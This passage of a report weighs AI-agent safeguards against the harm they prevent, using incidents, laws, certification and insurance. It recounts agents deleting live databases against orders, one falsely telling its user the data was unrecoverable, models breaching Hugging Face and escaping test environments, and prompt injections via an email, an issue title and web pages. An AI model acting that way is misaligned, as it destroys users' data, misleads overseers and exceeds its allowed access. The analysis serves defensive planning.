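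Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the ranking more credible. But it is not fully independent of AI developers. A paper on one of its competitions (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

### Safeguards that nobody has tested

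Tests like these can't measure the effect of a governance committee, because each test covers one run of an agent, which lasts minutes or hours, while a committee's decisions take effect over months. System documentation is also hard to test this way, since it helps when an engineer needs it in an emergency. An organisation can test an undo procedure by rehearsing it, but the result applies only to that organisation.

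The lack of results reflects how hard these safeguards are to study more than whether they work. If no experiment could have detected a committee's effect, the shop should keep its earlier estimate of that effect rather than lower it, and give it a wide range. A framework's request for a committee does not replace a test, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites standards and laws only to establish what they require.

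A large company could test a committee indirectly by sending it a random half of the company's proposed agents and letting managers approve the rest as usual. The company could then compare how many permissions each group received and how many simulated attacks on each group succeeded. If both groups had the same access and the same weaknesses, the committee would be hard to justify as a way of preventing harm.

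AgentStripes is an attempt to show how strong such evidence is. Naik and colleagues, most of them at the Indian company Algen.AI, rate one released version of an agent on 40 capabilities, such as stopping a run that would otherwise continue indefinitely. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the evidence behind it, ranging from the weakest, documentation, to the strongest, independent testing. Fixed rules turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7 "stripes". An agent can earn two stripes with documents and code, but to earn a third it must show its safety behaviour in actual runs.

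In October 2026, Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agent projects, using only code and documentation. Under the model's rules, none could earn more than two stripes. AI judges rated the projects. Seventeen earned one stripe, one earned two, and the judges couldn't decide the level of the other 12 because they had not seen the necessary files.

The judges kept 27 of 30 levels the same when they looked at the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 when they saw a different selection of evidence. A grade that changes half the time with the choice of files is too unstable to guide spending. Naik and colleagues, who revised the rules after seeing early results, acknowledge that they haven't yet validated the levels. The grades also describe how well a team has demonstrated a safeguard, not how much harm it prevents, so an independent test could firmly establish that a safeguard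 works even if it prevents almost no harm.

Separating the rating from the evidence is still useful. The shop could make its own list with one column for "we have a policy", another for "it is in the code" and a third for "we attacked it and it held".

### Why halving attacks may not halve losses

The shop's expected loss is $80,000 a year, made up of $60,000 from leaks after a hijacking and $20,000 from mass cancellations caused by the agent's own mistakes. A safeguard that halved successful hijackings would save at most $30,000, or 37.5% of the total, because it wouldn't prevent those mistakes.

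The saving shrinks further if attackers can keep trying. The table assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

| Attempts | Attacker gets in at 10% per attempt | Attacker gets in at 5% per attempt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 38% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 7% |

The results for Opus 4.5 show that attempts on real models are not independent, so the true reduction after 50 attempts would probably be larger than 7%. The reduction per attempt can also understate the reduction in harm. If a leak requires two successful hijackings in a row, one to find the data and one to send it out, lowering the chance of each from 10% to 5% lowers the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.25%, a reduction of 75%.

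The largest gap comes from differences in damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model labeled 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. The costs in this table are invented.

| Severity | Reports in every 1,000 | Cost of each | Total cost |
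|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 407 | $0 | $0 |
| Minor | 381 | $100 | $38,100 |
| Significant | 171 | $5,000 | $855,000 |
| Severe | 34 | $200,000 | $6,800,000 |

A safeguard that prevented 500 of these failures, all negligible or minor, could halve the failure rate but save as little as $9,300, about 0.1% of the loss. Preventing only the 34 severe failures would save 88% of the loss, although it would barely lower the failure rate.

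Multiplying a test result by a published average cost doesn't solve the problem. Cross reports an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Multiplying that by 2.87%, the share of attacks that got past GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's test, gives about $169,000. This would be the expected cost of one attempt only if real attacks were like those in the test and every success caused a breach of average cost. A shop that expects a leak to cost $600,000 and doesn't know how many attempts it will face can't use the figure to estimate its losses.

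Testers could close much of this gap by recording how many records each successful attack would have exposed, how much money it would have sent, and how many hours the damage would have taken to undo. The shop can do this itself with a copy of its agent, fake customers and a few dozen malicious emails. It could then estimate the damage per attack with and without each safeguard, and would need to guess only how often real attackers will try.

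## Which safeguards were missing when real agents caused harm?

Least privilege was missing most often. In five of the six cases below, an agent could reach data, passwords or networks that its task didn't require. The cases date from 2025 and 2026 and cover accidents, hijackings and deliberate misuse.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, whose platform creates software from users' descriptions. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

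Lemkin had told the agent to freeze all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval. But both instructions were only text for the model to read, and no software enforced them. The agent could reach the live records because Replit kept test data and customer data in a single database.

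Afterwards the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it anyway, so the lasting loss was mostly time. Another user might have believed the agent and given up.

Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving its restore function and planning a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Separating the databases is a form of least privilege and would have prevented the deletion. SaaStr doubts that the discussion mode would enforce a freeze.

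PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database in nine seconds in April 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a problem during a routine task in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held real customers' data. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

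The agent had found a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account with Railway, the cloud provider. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. Choosing a narrower token would have taken an engineer a few minutes at most, but finding every powerful token on every computer that an agent uses takes longer.

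Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion. The agent deleted the volume by a different route that had no such delay, though Railway has since added one. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

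Cursor's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, so written instructions failed in this case too. The online shop can't rely on its refund limit if that limit is only an instruction to its agent never to pay more than $200. Monitoring wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database either, since nobody can read an alert and react in nine seconds.

An undo procedure is much more valuable when the data would otherwise be lost permanently, as may have happened to a television production. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to the production server that wiped a finished season and months of work.

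Security frameworks already included the access limits that both companies lacked. Least privilege is a control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and appears in its Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to computer security. Both documents are voluntary for private companies unless a customer or a government contract requires them.

### Two hijackings, one of them only a demonstration

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. An outsider could have used a single email to make Copilot send out internal data without anybody clicking a link. Researchers at Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it in May and disclosed it in June.

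EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows what an attacker could have done, but there is no evidence that it harmed anyone. Although it scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in real use, but they also say that the private disclosure prevented harm.

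Microsoft had a filter for malicious instructions, a rule for removing outside links from Copilot's answers and a list of approved websites. It would probably have received credit for all three in a crosswalk, but the researchers got past them all. Copilot lacked a firm separation between strangers' emails and a company's own files. Reddy and Gujral match the failures to controls in NIST's catalogue, including least privilege and limits on the flow of information, and to entries on OWASP's 2023 list for language models. The frameworks therefore covered the missing protection, but in terms general enough for a company to believe it had complied.

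Even with a full technical account of an attack, it is hard to tell which safeguard would have been enough. Reddy and Gujral write that the EchoLeak attack would fail "by design" if Copilot never used unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. But in their table of defences, they mark a similar rule as failing to stop the final theft of data. They ran no experiments, so both claims are judgements.

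Early in 2026, an attacker hijacked an AI agent that the coding tool Cline used to sort problem reports from users. The attacker put instructions for the agent in the title of a report, and the agent obeyed. This led to the attacker getting the credential for publishing new versions of Cline. For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline also got a second AI agent with full access to their computer. There were about 4,000 downloads, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

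To sort reports, the agent only needed to read them and attach labels. Willison (2026) notes in *Clinejection* that it could also run commands and write files whenever any user filed a report. Limiting it to reading and labelling would probably have stopped the attack, even if the agent still obeyed the instructions in the report's title. Detecting the bad version and removing it after one hour would also have prevented about 3,500 downloads, assuming a steady rate of 500 an hour. OWASP's list of agent risks, which includes hijacking, had been out for only a few months, but the advice to restrict access was much older.

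Other attackers are trying the same approach on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The discovery doesn't show how many agents have paid.

### A test that reached a real company

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the system reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

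Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the intrusion. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The models had been in an internal cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI states in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had a suitable monitor but was not running it where it was needed. A company-wide crosswalk would still have listed monitoring as in place. OpenAI also plans new network and access protections across its research, which suggests that the models had been able to reach more than their test required.

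Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies reported similar escapes from test environments that summer. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to cybersecurity experts, those environments lacked both technical controls and outside monitoring. METR's president told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models, because there is too much data for people to read.

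### The October 2026 practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices three months after the Hugging Face breach. They refer to "super intelligence" agents, but this is just the US government's current term for AI in general. NIST, NSA and CISA group the ten by stage:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
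| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying the government<br>10. Sharing information publicly |

Only the first practice is mainly about prevention. Its ten parts include limiting access, using each piece of infrastructure only once where possible, restricting communication between agents, and having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. The second practice covers drills, incident severity scores, and outside auditors.

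Detection has two practices because a monitor can also fail. The recovery practice covers when it is safe to run an agent again. Restoring lost data, which mattered most to PocketOS, falls under preparation. The three agencies list clean copies for recovery and rehearsed recovery plans there, among established security measures.

The first practice asks operators to give agents clear instructions about the limits of their task and to restrict what the agents can access. Both are sensible, and a count of clauses would value them equally. But the two deleted databases suggest that they are far from equal, because Lemkin and PocketOS had both given clear instructions.

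The agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out prompt injection, so it would cover the two deletions and the Hugging Face breach but not EchoLeak or Cline. An organisation that planned only from these practices could overlook hijackings like EchoLeak and Cline, even though limiting access also helps against them.

### Misuse and the wrong victim

Ahmed (2026) reports that an amateur hacker used AI agents to breach 14 companies with very simple prompts. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an espionage campaign had used its coding agent, Claude Code.

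Screening users for misuse is the safeguard most relevant to these cases. It is part of access management, which is recommended in about half of Saeri and colleagues' documents. Large AI developers already screen users, so the screening was probably too weak rather than missing.

The 14 companies could not have screened the hacker, because the hacker was someone else's customer. If the shop bought a screening tool for its own refund agent, that would protect its customers from its staff, but it wouldn't protect the shop from a stranger using a different agent. The shop needs ordinary security against that stranger, such as installing software updates promptly and carefully controlling administrators' accounts. A ranking of agent safeguards should therefore not lead to spending cuts on those measures just because they aren't specific to AI.

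### How the cases compare with a crosswalk

The table groups the six cases by safeguard. A case can appear more than once because several safeguards might have stopped or limited the same harm.

| Safeguard | Cases in which it was missing or too weak | Did frameworks already ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Replit, PocketOS, EchoLeak, Cline, Hugging Face | Yes |
| Human approval enforced by software | Replit, PocketOS | Yes, in general terms |
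| Keeping untrusted text away from tool calls | EchoLeak, Cline | Partly |
| Logging and monitoring | Cline, Hugging Face | Yes |
| Tested backups and undo | Replit, PocketOS | Yes |
| Screening of users for misuse | The 14 breaches | In some |
| Governance committee | None clearly | Yes |
| System documentation | None clearly | Yes |

Forrester's crosswalk ranks a governance and oversight function first, but in these cases a committee ties for last with written documentation of what the agent is for. A different kind of documentation mattered at Replit, where the agent had no access to the company's own instructions for restoring data.

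The frameworks did include the most useful safeguard, least privilege. An organisation that worked through all their requirements would eventually have implemented it and become safer. But an organisation remains exposed if its money runs out first, or if an access policy satisfies the requirement while a powerful token stays on somebody's computer.

A good committee might still have prevented some of this harm. It could have refused to let any agent work on live data, or asked who had checked the network limits before a dangerous test. Published accounts rarely mention such decisions, partly because it is harder to notice that a review never happened than that an access token had too many permissions. The table therefore supports least privilege more strongly than it counts against committees.

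### Incidents that nobody counts

Known incidents are a selected sample. Lemkin and Crane told their stories on social media, and professional researchers went looking for EchoLeak. A shop whose agent sent 300 wrong refunds would have little reason to tell anyone. So coding agents and dramatic deletions are probably overrepresented. AI researchers told Johnson's publication that hundreds or thousands of escapes like those in the summer of 2026 may have occurred, far more than companies have described.

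Even longer lists of incidents don't show how often agents cause harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That would be a failure rate of about 1.9% if 10,000 agents were running, but 0.0019% if there were ten million. Nobody counts the agents that ran safely, so we can't tell which rate is closer. Cyera also sells AI security products, so it benefits if the number seems alarming.

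The same gap affects the table. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than they needed. Even if excess privileges had no effect on harm, there would be a 22% chance (0.74⁵) that five randomly chosen organisations all lacked least privilege, so the pattern in the table could easily be a coincidence. The sequence of events in each case is better evidence for least privilege. A token limited to the test project could not have deleted PocketOS's live data, however common powerful tokens are elsewhere.

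Hindsight also makes one safeguard look decisive when any of several would have worked. A narrower token, an enforced approval step or a 48-hour delay could each have prevented most of the harm to PocketOS. Because their effects overlap, crediting each with preventing the whole loss would count that loss three times.

The people involved also have reasons to favour different explanations. Crane mainly blamed Railway, while many users on X thought PocketOS should not have trusted an agent with critical work. Railway acknowledged problems with its own design in a post that also promoted its tools for agents. Incident records can be wrong about even basic facts. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data.

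The shop could collect better evidence from its own agent. NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to define and score near-misses, events that could have become incidents but didn't. Each time an access limit stops the agent from opening another customer's record, the shop could log the attempt and the agent's task, then estimate the harm the mistake would have caused. Many of those attempts would have been harmless, but after a year the shop would know how often the limit had prevented harm and how many tasks the agent had completed without triggering it.

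## What is coverage worth apart from the harm it prevents?

Satisfying frameworks can be worth the money even if it prevents no harm. It can spare an organisation fines, win customers who demand certificates, make insurance easier to buy and let staff reuse audit work. These benefits are often easier to estimate than prevented harm. The online shop can only guess how often a hijacked agent would leak its customers' data, but it knows what its largest customer's contract is worth and can ask whether that customer requires a certificate.

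### Fines and who faces them

Several AI laws take effect in the next two years, but many of the new duties fall on companies that train the largest models.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers | 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |
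| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, yearly audits | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord, hiring an auditor | The six companies that signed it | 31 December 2026 | None |

New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies that only use such models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The shop therefore has no duties under either state's law, however powerful the model its refund agent uses.

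The fines are modest even for a frontier developer. New York cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before the law took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of its annual revenue.

Three states, including Illinois and California, have frontier AI safety laws, but only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must check each year whether the developer complied with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer might therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a weak safety plan.

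Under the voluntary White House accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The planned controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the controls work, the shop may benefit as a customer of these companies, but it doesn't have to do anything itself.

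The EU AI Act matters more to ordinary businesses because its fines also apply to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. The maximum depends on the size of the company, under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XII*. Large companies face the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, while small and medium-sized ones face the lower. A July 2026 amendment gave slightly larger companies, called small mid-caps, the same relief for most violations but not for prohibited practices. These are the resulting maximums for three invented companies:

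| Company | Breach of a provider's or deployer's duty | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Small, turnover of €4 million | €120,000 | €280,000 |
| Small mid-cap, turnover of €100 million | €3 million | €35 million |
| Large, turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | €140 million |

If the shop were the small company and had a 1% chance each year of the maximum fine for breaching a duty, its expected penalty would be €1,200 a year, which is a small reason to buy a safeguard. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so most of the duties behind these fines don't apply to it.

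The dates also weaken the threat. The European Union's amendment exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. A company could avoid the duties for a while by leaving an old system alone, although few agents stay unchanged for long.

Regulators setting a fine must consider how much damage the violation caused, what the company did to reduce that damage, and which technical and organisational measures it had in place. A working safeguard can therefore lower a fine even if it doesn't prevent the violation, so in this case its legal value depends on how well it works.

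### Frameworks as a legal defence

Colorado came close to giving two frameworks direct legal value. Dhiman explains that the state's 2024 AI Act recognised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which lets an accused company escape liability by proving additional facts. Under the Act, those facts included following a recognised framework.

Nobody ever used the defence, because the state repealed the act before it took effect. The repeal was partly a response to objections from industry and the federal government, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026). *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement in May 2026, which will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

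The new law drops the affirmative defences along with the duties to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Companies must instead notify consumers, offer human review of adverse decisions and keep records for three years. Until 2030, they get 60 days to fix a violation before they face civil penalties, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. So a company that breaks the law can avoid those penalties by fixing the violation in time, whichever framework it follows.

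Lawsuits by people whom an agent has harmed are a separate risk. Trout and colleagues expect that certification will almost never settle a negligence case in the United States by itself. Their view is more credible because their lead author works for a company that develops a certification standard. American courts often judge negligence with the Hand formula, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

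B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction in the chance of harm and L the size of the harm. This is close to ranking by risk reduction per dollar, with outsiders' losses included. In the earlier example, least privilege cost the shop $20,000 a year and prevented $40,000 of expected loss. If the shop had skipped it and customers sued after a leak, they could use those figures against the shop, and a certificate would be a poor answer.

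The documents behind a certificate could still help if they show that the shop tested its agent, considered tighter access and had a reason for its decision. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to refer to NIST's framework more than to ISO/IEC 42001, partly because courts prefer free documents from public bodies. A coverage count gives the two equal weight, although one may be much more useful to a defendant.

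Some legal proposals would make certification more valuable. Under one, governments would license private organisations to test AI products, and companies whose products passed would be legally presumed to have taken proper care. Trout and colleagues warn that putting a standard into law too early could entrench requirements that have little to do with risk.

### Customers who ask for certificates

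For many companies, a certificate is worth more in sales than in avoided fines. A founder of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, told Fortune (2025) that the standard resembles SOC 2, a type of security audit report that helped startups win the trust of large customers. Lovable became the first coding agent platform to get an AIUC-1 certificate. Stan (2026) writes in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that the certificate came with insurance underwritten at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and was aimed at corporate purchasing departments.

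Public buyers can create similar demand. Dhiman reports that NIST's voluntary framework is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. A supplier can legally ignore the framework but may lose contracts by doing so.

To a seller, a certificate is worth the profit at stake multiplied by the increase in the seller's chance of winning the business. If a contract would bring $150,000 in profit and a certificate would raise a supplier's chance of winning it from 40% to 60%, the certificate is worth $30,000. If the buyer doesn't ask for one, it is worth nothing in that sale. Most people returning shoes to a shop have never heard of ISO/IEC 42001, so the shop's certificate is probably valuable only with its few corporate customers.

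Certificates can also save work for buyers and suppliers. Suppose ten corporate customers would each spend 20 hours questioning a supplier about its agent. If each could read a good audit report in two hours instead, they would save a total of 180 hours, which might exceed the time spent on the audit. But if buyers demand a certificate and still send their own questionnaires, the supplier has to go through the audit and answer the questionnaires too.

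Some of the commercial benefit comes at competitors' expense. The first certified supplier may win contracts from its rivals, but once they all have certificates, none has an advantage and all still pay for audits. A certificate may still be worth buying for a particular supplier, since being the only one without it could be expensive. But adding up what suppliers would pay for certificates overstates the benefit to society.

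### Insurance for agents

Insurance can keep a shop in business after a bad leak and ensure that customers receive compensation the shop couldn't afford by itself. It doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm.

Many businesses may have less cover than they think. Older policies often covered losses from AI without mentioning it, and insurers are now either covering those losses explicitly or excluding them. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use a standard form to exclude certain generative AI harms from general liability policies. Some British insurers are writing AI cover into their policies while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In a 2026 survey cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, one in five insurance professionals said clients had already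 suffered losses linked to AI.

AIUC-1 is meant to make such risks easier to insure. An auditor checks a company's safeguards, and testers attack the agent to see whether it meets required scores. An underwriter, who decides whether to offer insurance and at what price, can then use the results instead of the applicant's answers to a questionnaire. Testers repeat the tests every quarter because agents change quickly. By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001 requires reliability testing but sets no score to reach. An underwriter reading an ISO certificate would learn that a company tests its agent but not how well the agent did.

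ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first company to get insurance backed by AIUC-1. The certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. But ElevenLabs' platform runs over three million agents for other businesses. If one of those businesses gave its agent access to payroll, that could create a risk the simulations didn't include.

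No insurer appears to have published claims data showing that certified agents cause smaller losses than uncertified ones. The standard dates only from 2025, so insurers have had little time to collect such data, and losses may be too rare to reveal a difference among a small number of customers. As with Cyber Essentials, a simple comparison would also be biased because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. An insurer's willingness to cover an agent doesn't show that the agent is safe either, because the insurer can profit from covering a dangerous agent if the premium is high enough.

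Independent evidence is especially important because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, and designs and prices the insurance. A licensed insurer issues the policy and pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes that such arrangements can include extra commission when losses are low. That would give AIUC a reason to reject dangerous agents, but ordinary commission on each policy would encourage it to accept them.

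Property insurers set a hopeful precedent in 1894 when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire risks of electrical equipment. Its mark still helps buyers and insurers decide which products to trust. One of its standards, from 1996, covers devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code began to require these devices in 1999. According to Trout and colleagues, yearly home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Better wiring and appliances may explain part of that fall, but AI insurers could try to measure the same kind of outcome.

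Dedicated AI policies currently pay up to $50 million, which is far too little for the largest companies but plenty for the shop. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. With that exclusion, the shop might have no cover if a model's mistake led to the mass cancellation. A lapsed certificate can also let an insurer refuse a claim, so the shop should read the conditions before paying for an audit to get a lower premium.

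### Reusing audit work

An organisation that has to satisfy several frameworks can save a lot of time by gathering its evidence once. For example, the shop's engineer might spend ten hours per framework collecting evidence about a safeguard from scratch, or ten hours building a shared file plus two hours adapting it to each framework.

| Frameworks the shop must satisfy | Separate work | Shared work | Hours saved |
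|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

A coverage count is useful here because evidence about a widely cited safeguard can serve more audits. But it should include only the frameworks the shop has to satisfy. If the shop needs one certificate, the other six ticks in its crosswalk save no time, and a shared evidence file takes more work than it saves.

Lawmakers can increase these savings. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU's July amendment requires the European Commission to request technical standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that manufacturers can follow a single set. Frontier developers already have a similar advantage in the United States, where California, New York and Illinois use much the same template. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and the other two allow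 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours can meet all three deadlines, except when imminent danger to life requires faster action.

Dhiman's model lets an organisation keep one library of safeguards and evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act, but he stresses that voluntary certification is not interchangeable with legal conformity. The same test report might support both an ISO audit and an assessment under the Act, but a crosswalk can hide the fact that passing one doesn't mean passing the other. The model is conceptual, and he has not yet field-tested how much work it saves.

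### One law or ten recommendations

A requirement is binding if it applies to the organisation and someone can impose a consequence for ignoring it. A citation shows only that a document mentions the safeguard. An unweighted coverage count gives binding requirements and mere mentions equal weight, which can put a company's legal priorities in the wrong order.

Suppose a lender's agent rejects 500 loan applicants a year in Colorado, and that ten voluntary frameworks recommend a governance committee while only Colorado's new law requires a notice to rejected applicants. The committee scores 10 by citation count and the notice scores 1. But the state attorney general, who alone enforces the law, can seek up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each missing notice counted as a violation, the lender could be fined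 up to $10 million a year. Ignoring all ten recommendations would bring no fines, so the lender should send the notices first.

The shop could correct its crosswalk by checking, for each citation, whether the requirement applies to the shop, when it takes effect, and what happens if the shop doesn't comply. It can then estimate the cost of not complying, which is the penalty term in the investment models, and enter zero where there is none. This would probably eliminate most of its seven frameworks. If two remaining rules carry separate fines for the same omission, the shop should add the fines, so the number of binding rules can still matter.

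Voluntary requirements can become binding. A customer can write a voluntary framework into a contract, and an insurer can require a certificate for cover. New York's law requires the largest frontier developers to follow the safety plans they publish, which makes their own promises legal duties. Legal duties can also disappear. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, which could include New York's.

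Many companies that prepared for the June 2026 deadline of Colorado's first AI act probably adopted procedures that the law no longer requires, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon. When the state repealed the act, an impact assessment written only to support a defence under it lost its legal value, but a limit on which records an agent can open would have kept preventing leaks.

### What coverage costs

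The fee for an audit is often the smaller part of its cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop already has the committee, documents and logs needed for a certificate but has not yet limited its agent's access. The certificate would protect $45,000 a year in expected profit from its large customer, cut its insurance premium by $5,000 and avoid $1,000 in expected fines, for a total of $51,000. The auditor charges $15,000, and the engineer spends 250 hours preparing the evidence, which costs $20,000 at $80 an hour. The total cost is $35,000, so the shop gains $16,000.

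The result changes if the shop has only one engineer and can't hire another. The same 250 hours could go into least privilege, which would prevent $40,000 of expected loss. The audit then costs the shop $55,000, and it would do better to limit the agent's access first. The result also depends almost entirely on one customer. If that customer doesn't insist on a certificate, the benefits fall to $6,000 and the audit isn't worth buying even at the lower cost.

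False assurance can cost more than the audit. Because the agent passed the audit, a manager might raise the limit for automatic refunds from $200 to $2,000. If an attacker then tricked the agent into paying 50 refunds at the limit, the shop would lose $100,000 instead of $10,000, even though the agent was no easier to trick than before. Insurance can have a similar effect if managers take less care because the insurer will pay, which is one reason insurers usually make policyholders bear part of each loss.

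Outsiders can also read too much into a certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly checks, and the shop might replace its model several times in that period. A customer who sees the certificate may assume somebody has tested the current agent. The shop could prevent this by publishing the date of its last attack test, the version it tested and the faults it has not yet fixed.

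## How do the two rankings compare on one list of safeguards?

In the invented example below, one company buys safeguards in order of coverage count and another buys them in order of risk reduction per dollar. The first company spends slightly more and is left with almost three times the expected loss. The gap depends on the figures chosen, so it is worth checking how much they would have to change to reverse the result.

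### A worked example with invented figures

A hypothetical travel company has an agent that reads customers' emails, changes bookings and issues refunds. Without safeguards, the company expects to lose $600,000 a year to outsiders who hijack the agent, $200,000 to the agent's own destructive mistakes and $100,000 to misuse by people with a valid login. It can spend up to $260,000 a year on safeguards. These figures and those in the table, including the coverage counts, are invented.

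| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Frameworks that cite it (of 5) | Cut in hijack losses | Cut in mistake losses | Cut in misuse losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance committee | $100,000 | 5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| System documentation | $60,000 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Logging and monitoring | $100,000 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 40% |
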